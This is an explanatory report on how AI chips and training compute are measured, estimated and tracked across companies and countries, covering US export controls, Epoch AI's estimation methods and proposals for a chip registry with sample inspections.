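# Tracking AI chips and training compute across companies and countries

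## AI chips and what there is to record about them

An AI chip is a data-centre processor, such as Nvidia's H100, designed for training and running AI models. Tracking AI chips means recording where they are, who owns them, who uses them and for what, as well as how much computing developers use to train their largest models. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of the most powerful chips to China. By then, researchers on AI policy had started to work out how a government might regulate AI through its hardware. Much of the information already exists in factory records, shipping papers, licence files and cloud companies' billing systems. But companies buy, lease and rent chips through subsidiaries in several countries, and the records are rarely brought together.

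The most important export rules today are American, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces them. An export licence is BIS's permission to send particular goods to a particular recipient for a stated use, often with conditions. Companies may also need a licence to move goods between foreign countries or transfer them within one. Applications can require extensive evidence. For example, a rule on chip exports to China in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, required applicants to show that the buyer would screen anyone using the chips remotely, to list remote users with ties to eight places including China, Russia and Iran, and to have an outside laboratory test every shipment.

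BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. In November 2025 BIS suspended for a year a rule that had extended listings to subsidiaries. According to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, the restrictions went back to generally covering only the organisation on the list. The chip controls are wider, because exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to any firm whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, is headquartered in China, even if the firm itself is elsewhere. BIS restated this in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

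### From designer to cloud customer

Nvidia designs the H100 chip but owns no factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), manufactures it with machines from the Dutch company ASML. TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. At this stage, Nvidia knows what the chip can do, and TSMC knows how many it has made and who ordered them.

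TSMC may not know who is really placing an order. CSIS also reports the allegation that Huawei, the Chinese technology firm, obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. BIS set out extra checks for foundries and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under these rules, a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless BIS has approved or authorised the chip's designer or the foundry can rebut the presumption. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a November 2026 rule left fewer ways to rebut it.

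Next, a packaging company or TSMC itself joins the bare chip to its memory, and someone tests the result. An inspector could now count the working chip. Manufacturers also tag these chips with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove, as Balwit noted in the magazine Asterisk in 2023.

A server maker then builds the chip into a server, typically with seven others. After that, the trade is mostly in servers, so linking a chip's number to a place depends on whether the server maker recorded which chips went into which server. The server maker may sell directly to a data-centre operator or through a distributor. A distributor knows its customer and a delivery address, but it has no particular reason to know whether the customer resold the server a month later, and Nvidia has even less. Nvidia does keep some contact with buyers. According to its datasheet, the H100s it sells for mainstream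 servers come with a five-year software subscription that includes support, but a buyer with something to hide can choose not to use it.

The data-centre operator knows the most about a chip's current use, including its building and rack, the power it draws and the customer account it serves. The operator can also cut a user off, if necessary by disconnecting the power. It usually does not know what the customer is computing, and finding out would mean monitoring the customer's work, which raises problems of privacy and trade secrets. The cloud customer knows what it is computing but may not know which physical chips it used. The customer may also be reselling the computing time.

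So companies near the top of the supply chain know which chip it is, while those at the bottom know what it is used for. BIS has begun to get some of the information about use back to exporters. It now expects them to obtain and keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

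### How to measure chips and training

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large quantities. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that went into it, and the speed of a chip is measured in FLOP per second. The size of a run equals the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run in seconds, and the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach.

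An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, 20,000 of them would take about 58 days to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed. At 40 percent of peak, the same job would take nearly five months.

Export law uses a different measure, total processing performance or TPP, because chips can work on numbers of different lengths and go faster on shorter ones. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines it as

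TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, as it does on manufacturers' datasheets. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

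Glenn Lockwood, who keeps reference notes on supercomputing hardware, lists the H100 at 989.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the TPP is 989.4 × 16, or about 15,800. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, because the chip is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long.

Nvidia's datasheet gives the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, which documents the chips in the university's own cluster, explains that the starred values assume "sparsity", a shortcut for data with many zeros in it, and that the values are half as large without it. BIS counts only the speed without the shortcut, so a TPP calculated from the starred figure comes out at nearly 32,000, twice the correct value.

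BIS's 2023 rule put any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, about a third of an H100's, under its strictest heading. The heading also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they had a high "performance density" (TPP divided by the area of the silicon). Without the density test, buyers could get around the TPP limit by buying more small, dense chips. For chips below 4,800, coverage also depends on whether the maker designed or marketed them for data centres, which leaves out most gaming chips.

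TPP can be added up across chips, so it can also measure all the chips in a building together. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips abroad applies above 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s.

Outside legal rules, people mostly count AI chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, calculates these in its *AI Chip Sales* database by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026.

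TPP and H100-equivalents usually rank chips similarly, because a chip's speed tends to double when the length of the numbers it processes halves. Both measures also have the weakness of using only theoretical peak speed, which leaves out memory and the connections between chips. Nvidia's H200, for example, counts as exactly one H100 on both measures because it has the same peak speed, even though it has more and faster memory.

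### Four facts about one chip

A record can hold four facts about a chip: where it is, who owns it, who uses it and what it is used for. These are easy to confuse, and the distinctions often matter, though not when a company keeps its own chips in its own building.

The same AI chips can correctly be recorded under different countries, depending on whether the record covers where they are, who owns them, who uses them or what they are for. For example, a rack of H100s might stand in a data centre in Malaysia run by a Malaysian company, while a leasing firm in Japan owns the servers. A company in Singapore might rent the computing time to train a model for its parent in China, which will put the model into its own products.

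The example is invented, but it follows a real pattern. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that in the middle of this decade, companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but appeared able to rent time on them in neighbouring countries, where demand for data centres rose. In the CSIS analysis, critics of location checks make the related point that a chip in Singapore would have the same location whether an American university or a Chinese military contractor was using it.

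Ownership is also a misleading measure of AI developers' computing power. Some leading developers mainly rent theirs, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so a list of owners would make them look much smaller than they are. Epoch AI keeps separate datasets on how many chips exist, who owns them and who uses them, and added the one on users only in September 2026.

The facts also go out of date at different speeds. A server may stay in one building for years and change hands once or twice, but its user can change within the hour and its task with every new job. A register updated at each sale could keep an accurate record of owners and perhaps locations. The only practical source of information about users and tasks is whoever runs the machines.

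### What the record is for

How much of this information a government needs depends on its purpose. Export control enforcement is the purpose most extensively covered by law. BIS's stated aim in 2023 was to limit China's ability to get technology for modernising its military. For that, it needs to know where a chip went, who received it and who owns the recipient, and since November 2026 also who is using the chip remotely. It has little reason to track a chip that stays in the United States and is used by a US company.

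If a chip is one of 20,000 training a new model, a safety regulator concerned with dangerous capabilities wants to know who the developer is, how much training compute the model has used and what safety tests it has been through. Who owns the servers hardly matters. Under the 2023 executive order, companies mostly had to report this kind of information, including large training runs and the results of safety tests, although they also had to report where their biggest clusters were. Balwit proposed that developers register large training runs in advance, and that the data centre might file its own report as a check on the developer's.

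A third use, still hypothetical, is verifying an agreement between states to limit how much AI computing each has or what they do with it. This would be the most demanding use. Depending on the agreement's terms, it could require all four facts, and they would have to come from a government with a motive to hide something. It would also require some assurance that the list of chips is complete. An export agency can use records that cover only the chips passing through its licensing system, but a treaty partner has to worry about chips that were never recorded, including those the other side made for itself.

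### Why chips, and how far they can be trusted as a guide

All three uses depend on hardware being the right thing to watch. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives the fullest argument for this, based on a comparison between hardware and the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the copies remain if the original is deleted. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A chip, however, can only be in one place at a time, and nobody else can use it while one user has its full capacity.

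Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and according to Balwit, fewer than two dozen facilities in the world were capable of producing them.

The argument is stronger for clusters than for single chips. Satellite images and electricity use would not reveal a single server, and smugglers can move many chips one server at a time. Sastry and colleagues add that some data centres could be underground or inside other industrial sites, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are running in it.

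A more fundamental problem is that compute may be a poor guide to what a model can do. The case for using it comes from scaling laws, the finding that a model's error on its training task falls steadily as developers increase computing power, data and model size. But a lower error at predicting the next word does not translate directly into skill at tasks such as designing a pathogen, and the paper calls training compute "only a high-level proxy" for capabilities. Algorithms improve, so the same amount of compute produces a better model over time and any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, usually with far less compute than that run used.

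A count of chips is an even rougher guide to training compute, because most AI computing goes into running models rather than training them. Amazon's cloud business once estimated that running models made up 90 percent of its AI workload. A company with 100,000 H100s may be using nearly all of them to answer customers' questions. Companies can also rent chips, so one that owns none may have rented enough to train one of the largest models in the world.

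## Who holds AI chips today and how it is estimated

People outside the industry can only roughly estimate who holds the world's AI chips, using company accounts, building permits and satellite photographs. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called the hyperscalers) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI calculates these shares by estimating how many chips manufacturers have sold and dividing them among the buyers, so errors in the sales figures carry over into the shares.

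### Counting chips from company accounts

Nvidia rarely says how many chips it has sold, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data starts with the part of that revenue from AI computing hardware. Epoch AI splits this amount among chip models using Nvidia's remarks to investors, then divides each model's share by an average price to estimate how many were sold.

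In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware was about $102 billion, including a little software and cloud income. Roughly 80 percent came from the H100 and the similar H200, both from its Hopper generation. Epoch AI estimates that their average price in 2024 was between $25,000 and $32,000. Dividing the revenue from these chips by their price gives 2.6 to 3.3 million chips, a range that reflects only the uncertainty about price.

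There has been one good chance to check the method. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is about 8 percent above his figure for Hopper and about 15 percent below his figure for Blackwell.

The evidence is thinner for other manufacturers. Google gets its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates their number from Broadcom's revenue and an estimate of what each chip costs to make. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. It is least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals (ranges it thinks have a 90 percent chance of containing the true number) span about a factor of two. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves,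 which it considers a small part of the total.

Chips that have been sold may also not be in use yet. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and the chips can take months to start running in a data centre.

### Dividing the chips among their buyers

Nvidia reports what share of its data-centre revenue comes from large cloud companies as a group, which was about half for most of 2025, but not how much each hyperscaler buys. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data combines Nvidia's statements with estimates by financial analysts and research firms. The research firm Omdia, for example, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's AI chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000. Epoch AI averaged such estimates and attributed 21 percent of Nvidia's 2024 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 11 percent to Meta, and 8 percent each to Amazon and Google.

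Analysts published less about 2025, so Epoch AI turned to capital spending, the money companies put into buildings and equipment. Companies report the total but not how much of it went on AI chips. The total is still a useful check on estimates for Meta and Microsoft, which rely mainly on Nvidia chips. If Meta had stayed at 11 percent of Nvidia's sales, Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, even as it spent more on AI. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13 percent. The check is of little use for Google and Amazon, because both spend heavily on their own chips and Amazon also builds warehouses.

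Money then has to become chips. Hyperscalers pay perhaps 5 to 10 percent less than other buyers, so each dollar buys them more. If they make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, their number of chips is higher than their share of revenue suggests by a factor of

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d).

When h is one half, the correction is between 1.03 and 1.06. This is much smaller than the uncertainty in the analysts' estimates, and the analysts mostly do not publish their methods.

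On these estimates, Google is the largest owner, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, nearly 4 million of which is TPUs. That is a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of around 20 million. Google is followed by Microsoft with just under 3.5 million, Amazon with about 2.5 million, Meta with about 2.3 million and Oracle with just over a million.

The split between American and Chinese companies is based on where the owner is headquartered. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that its ownership data do not show which country the chips are in, and that American hyperscalers often build data centers abroad.

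### Finding the buildings

Researchers can also estimate who holds AI chips by studying data centres, and this method does give locations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database describes how its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. After learning that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

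A data centre looks much like a warehouse or factory from above, except for its rows of cooling units with fans on top, backup generators along the walls and a nearby electrical substation. The generators usually run on diesel and normally need an air-quality permit, which lists their number and power. Permits are a good guide to what a company plans to build, but plans change, and backup power at the largest sites increasingly falls well below the power the data centre can draw.

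Satellite images are better for what is there now. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the amount of cooling equipment indicates how much computing equipment the building can support. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and the number of fans, and then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

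IT power is the electricity available to servers and network equipment. The whole facility typically draws 20 to 50 percent more. Cooling adds to the total because power supplies and lighting give off heat too.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre-wide fans, at one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

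Few estimates can be checked this well. In principle, a cooling unit's true capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of it, but this was not an independent test because Epoch AI had used the same figures to adjust the model. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time. Mistaking one kind of cooler for another can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

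Other researchers would have some trouble repeating the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model privately.

In late November 2026 the database had 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI lists more sites in the United States than in any other country. On 3 December it estimated that these sites held 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. So more than half of the world's AI chips are probably in buildings that the database does not include. Many may be in data centres under 100 megawatts, which attract less news coverage and are harder to spot.

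The largest Chinese sites may be much smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. But the page's coverage outside the United States is still growing, and fewer permits may be available there as evidence.

### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

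Estimating how many chips a data centre holds from its power use requires knowing or assuming which chips it uses, because some do more computing per watt than others. Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power in the database, at 1,037 megawatts, and an estimated 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts but 1.11 million H100-equivalents, because its Nvidia Blackwell chips do more computing per watt than Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

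OpenAI, for example, has disclosed that the chips it uses had an electrical capacity of about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI takes this to mean IT power. A server with eight H100s needs about 1,275 watts per chip, including processors, memory and cooling fans. Network switches and other equipment add about 14 percent, so each H100 accounts for 1,275 × 1.14, or about 1,453 watts. Blackwell chips are usually installed as GB200s, which need about 2,090 watts per chip on the same basis, and each chip is as fast as 2.53 H100s.

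OpenAI has not said how many of each it uses. Epoch AI assumes that they follow Nvidia's overall sales, with a delay of a few months for installation, which gives about 148 Hopper chips for every 100 Blackwells. A group of that size draws

148 × 1,453 + 100 × 2,090 = about 424,000 watts

and counts as 148 + 253 = 401 H100-equivalents. That is roughly 945 per megawatt, so 1,900 megawatts come to about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's full model, which also includes some older chips, has a central estimate of 1.74 million and a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

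The estimate of 1.8 million H100-equivalents depends heavily on the assumptions. The same 1,900 megawatts would power 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s, and 2.3 million if they were all GB200s. If OpenAI's figure was for whole buildings, and the buildings drew 1.4 times as much power as the computing equipment in them, the estimate would drop to about 1.3 million.

A second calculation gives some support to the first. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at market rental prices would pay for about 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

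### Chips that one company owns and another uses

OpenAI rents nearly all of the chips it uses, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist AI cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic also relied almost entirely on rented chips in 2025, mostly from Amazon and Google. The ownership data list all of these rented chips under the cloud companies.

The table compares the usage estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with ownership estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

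| Developer | Used | 90 percent interval | Owned by the developer or its parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Almost none |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 5.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Almost none |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.3 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.55 |

The five developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of what manufacturers had sold.

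Some of these estimates rest on weak evidence. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI knows from Google's finance chief that about half of Google's AI computing goes to the cloud business, but has to guess how much of each half serves DeepMind. The ranking of OpenAI and DeepMind could easily be reversed.

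Rental deals can also quickly change who uses the chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, agreed to rent another 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October 2026, while renting out some of its own to Anthropic.

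### Where the estimates go wrong

When several companies share a project, it is easy to count the same chips more than once. For example, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or part-own the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Oracle reportedly buys all the computing hardware there, and OpenAI uses it. Someone adding up company announcements could credit the same chips to OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe. Epoch AI avoids this by assigning them to Oracle alone. It also assigns all of Colossus 2 to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. This keeps the total right, but Epoch AI's informal judgment of who controls the chips may differ from the legal answer, especially where a special-purpose company holds them.

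Private buyers' holdings are harder to estimate than those of a listed company such as CoreWeave, which publishes its power capacity and also gave its number of chips at the end of 2024. Epoch AI could therefore estimate CoreWeave's holdings at the end of 2025 quite closely, at about 850,000 H100-equivalents including chips waiting for installation. Many of the dozens of smaller AI cloud companies disclose much less. Roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power belongs to owners that Epoch AI cannot fully break down, including these smaller companies, government-backed projects and businesses that buy their own servers.

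Even Nvidia has to estimate where some of its chips go. About a fifth of its revenue in its latest financial year came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, many of them presumably server makers. Nvidia estimated that 76 percent of its data-centre revenue from these customers was for end users in the United States and Europe. An investigator who sees only the first sale would attribute all of those chips to Taiwanese companies.

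The 5 percent figure for China is weak because it relies on simplifying assumptions and leaves out some chips. Epoch AI treats Chinese buyers as one group, assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to them and assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made. The figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Adding the top of that range could more than double the Chinese share, but Chinese companies would still be far behind the American hyperscalers.

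It is sometimes unclear who uses the chips at a site, even when the owner is known. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry lists Google as the owner of about 199,000 H100-equivalents and the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Cloud companies often keep their tenants secret, and a photograph of the roof doesn't show who uses the chips inside. Some of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

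### Training compute

As of October 2026, there appeared to be no public estimate of the training compute of any closed frontier model (a leading model whose developer does not publish the model itself) released that year. Estimates of chip holdings can provide only an upper limit. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents, running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, could do about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, about fifty times the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^26. The actual training runs probably used far less, because about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went into running models for users, and in 2024 most of its research computing went into experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

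Knowing the size of a cluster also does not help much in estimating how many chips a training run uses. Meta said in late 2024 that it was using a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s for its Llama 4 models, but the largest training run it disclosed the next year used 32,000.

A verifier with only public data can therefore identify companies with enough chips to cross a training threshold, but cannot tell which of them have crossed it. The list would also have gaps, because 20,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in about five months and would fit in one of the small data centres that satellite searches are most likely to miss.

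## How a chip registry would work

A chip registry would be a full list of individual AI chips, showing who holds each one and where it is. Whoever ran it would update it each time a chip changed hands. Nobody keeps such a list, so researchers have to estimate who holds the chips. Several researchers have proposed a registry since 2023, but as of late 2026 no government appeared to have set one up.

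Governments and companies already keep similar records, but these may not show who has the chips now. Suppose BIS licenses an exporter to send 10,000 chips to a data-centre company in Thailand. The exporter ships 6,000, and a year later the company sells 1,000 of them to another firm in Thailand without telling anyone. The licence file still lists 10,000 chips. The customs record, which the exporter files electronically before the goods leave, lists 6,000. The manufacturer's warranty database might list all 6,000 serial numbers under the first buyer until someone asks for a repair. An accurate registry would show 5,000 chips at the first company and 1,000 at the second.

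Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out this problem in BIS's own files. An inspector could compare the chips in a data centre with licence applications and export filings, but these show the total shipped over the years, not what is there now. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. The exception was a scheme for pre-approved foreign data centres, which had to keep such logs and report twice a year. The November 2026 rule on remote access removed the scheme, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

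### What an entry would contain

The proposals differ in detail, but a registry that served the purposes described earlier would need roughly these fields.

| Field | What it records | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier | A number or key unique to one chip | Nothing |
| Type | The model, and so its TPP | Nothing |
| Holder | The company answerable for the chip | A sale or other transfer |
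| Holder's ultimate parent | The company at the top of the holder's chain of ownership | A transfer or a takeover |
| Site | The building where the chip is | A move |
| Date | When each change took effect | Every new event |
| Status | In transit, in use, in storage, under repair, lost or destroyed | Installation, failure, loss or scrapping |

The other fields in a registry entry are useless if the chip's identifier is wrong. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip, where an inspector can read it physically or electronically, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* treats the cost of adding a good physical identifier as an open question. Avellar and Grunewald warn that the serial numbers on chips and racks could be forged. They suggest using these numbers for a quick first check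 and then confirming some of them by attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a built-in cryptographic key.

A registry would also need to define "holder." Shavit's directory would list owners, while *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes recording who is responsible for a chip at each moment. If a leasing firm in Japan owns servers in a Malaysian company's building, the owner and the responsible party may be different companies, and the registry would need either a rule for choosing between them or a field for each.

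The field listing an operator's parent company can go out of date even if no chips move. If a Chinese company bought a Malaysian operator, thousands of entries could become wrong at once.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would add each chip's past owners and declared use to the registry. The declared use would be hard to keep current. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts declared use in a separate register, where data-centre operators would list the jobs they run, the size of each job and the model or project it belongs to. An operator could probably fake entries in a basic version of this register, because nobody would rerun the jobs to check.

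### From the foundry to the scrapyard

Chips are made on wafers, discs of silicon that are later cut into individual chips. Few foundries can make advanced chips, so Shavit would start there, monitoring production lines to count the chips made worldwide. The wafers then go to packaging companies, which are more numerous, and he would require secure transport between steps. The packager is the natural place to open a registry entry for each chip, because that is where a tested, working chip first exists. The number of new entries plus rejects should match the number of chips the foundry sent.

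After that, sellers would have to report every sale. Shavit and *Domestic frontier AI regulation* both propose holding the last recorded holder responsible if a chip goes missing. This would give sellers a good reason to report sales promptly, because they would remain responsible for a chip until they reported its sale.

This would be a large change from current US law. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and server makers are generally not liable for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert them. BIS does forbid companies from avoiding such knowledge. The few big distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, sell mostly through a much larger number of small resellers around the world, each of which would also have to file reports.

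Reporting is even harder to enforce when one foreign company resells chips to another. Convergence Analysis, a research group that evaluated a US registration policy before the 2024 election, found precedents for making American organisations report transfers of sensitive goods, such as arms export rules. It found none for enforcing such reports when neither party is American. The US government could try to enforce them by expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with American technology, and by threatening to cut off companies that refused to report.

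The registry also has to record repairs, because a replacement chip has a different number from the one it replaces. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45 percent were replaced each year. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. The figure is useful for spotting fraud, since an operator could secretly sell chips and report them as broken and scrapped. One that wrote off 5 percent a year would stand out. But the rate is only a rough estimate, because 0.45 percent of 1,056 is about five chips a year.

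The last entry records the chip's destruction. Shavit suggests that if one owner reports losing many chips, or destroying them beyond recognition, the authorities should investigate whether the owner is lying.

### Who would keep the registry

Most American proposals would have BIS run the registry. Convergence Analysis suggested an executive order directing BIS to set up a registry in two parts, with chip vendors registering new chips and later holders reporting transfers. Registering new chips looked fairly easy because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market for AI chips sold to others, so the government would need to deal with only two or three companies. Companies such as Google that design chips for their own use mostly rent out access to them instead of selling them.

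BIS would have legal authority to enforce a chip registry. It can refuse future licences to a company whose reports turn out to be false, and it can compare entries with licence and export filings it already holds. But the registry would depend on foreign companies and governments for information about what happens to chips after export. Avellar and Grunewald want the registry to cover re-exports from third countries but admit that some countries may not cooperate.

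Some of those countries may start collecting their own information. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia would then know how many chips arrive at each data centre, but might not have the serial numbers needed to follow a chip to its next owner.

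Manufacturers could keep the registry, perhaps through an industry association, one of the possible homes Balwit listed in Asterisk. They already assign the serial numbers and talk to customers about repairs and software. The registry could be quick to set up because it would need no new agency. But each manufacturer would see only its own chips, and it could lose customers if the registry revealed diversion. It would also have little power to make a foreign reseller answer its questions. The registry would probably need some kind of legal duty and outside audit, and it would then start to resemble a BIS registry with the data stored elsewhere.

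Shavit argues for an international body so that governments can check each other's chip counts, since none would accept a rival's word. He proposes that a consortium of governments monitor every advanced foundry and keep a directory that all sides trust. Sales of lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto silicon, would reveal new foundries. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that secretly building a factory for untraced "ghost chips" would be extremely difficult. An international registry is the only design that could cover chips from every country, but it requires the consent of the countries it would monitor.

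A BIS registry seems the most practical option for enforcing export controls, because it could start with a few American vendors and be useful before it was complete. An agreement between the United States and China would need something closer to Shavit's directory.

### Checking a sample of the chips

A registry is only as good as the reports that go into it, so someone has to compare it with the actual chips. Checking every chip is unnecessary. If 1 percent of the chips in a register are missing from their recorded places, a chip picked at random has a 99 percent chance of being where it should be. The chance that 299 random picks are all in place is 0.99^299, or just under 5 percent. Inspectors who check 299 chips therefore have a

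1 − 0.99^299 = 95 percent

chance of finding at least one missing.

The size of the register has little effect on the number of checks needed. A register of a million chips still requires 299. A register of only 1,000 requires 258, because the inspectors are checking a noticeable share of the list. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed is 3 divided by the share of chips that are missing.

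However, as the register grows, inspectors need to detect a smaller share of missing chips. One percent of a million chips is 10,000, which is enough for a serious training cluster. Inspectors would need 2,995 checks to have the same chance of noticing 1,000 missing chips out of a million.

Honest mistakes can also cause discrepancies. If clerks mistyped 0.5 percent of the entries and nobody cheated, inspectors making 299 checks would still find at least one discrepancy about 78 percent of the time. A missing chip is a reason to ask questions, but inspectors would need to know how often ordinary errors occur before treating it as evidence of smuggling.

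The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose the chips and that the holder cannot prepare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends random samples, random timing and short notice, partly to prevent cover-ups. But 299 randomly chosen chips could be in a hundred buildings in twenty countries, which would make visiting them expensive.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a way around this, building on *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from CNAS, a Washington think tank. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from its registry and ask the holders to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would check each chip and return it. Data centres already replace broken chips, so removing one should be easy, and BIS could lend a replacement. A smuggler could fly a chip from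 southern China to Singapore well within 48 hours, so Avellar and Grunewald would also require holders to use an established shipping company, whose records would make it harder to hide where the parcel came from.

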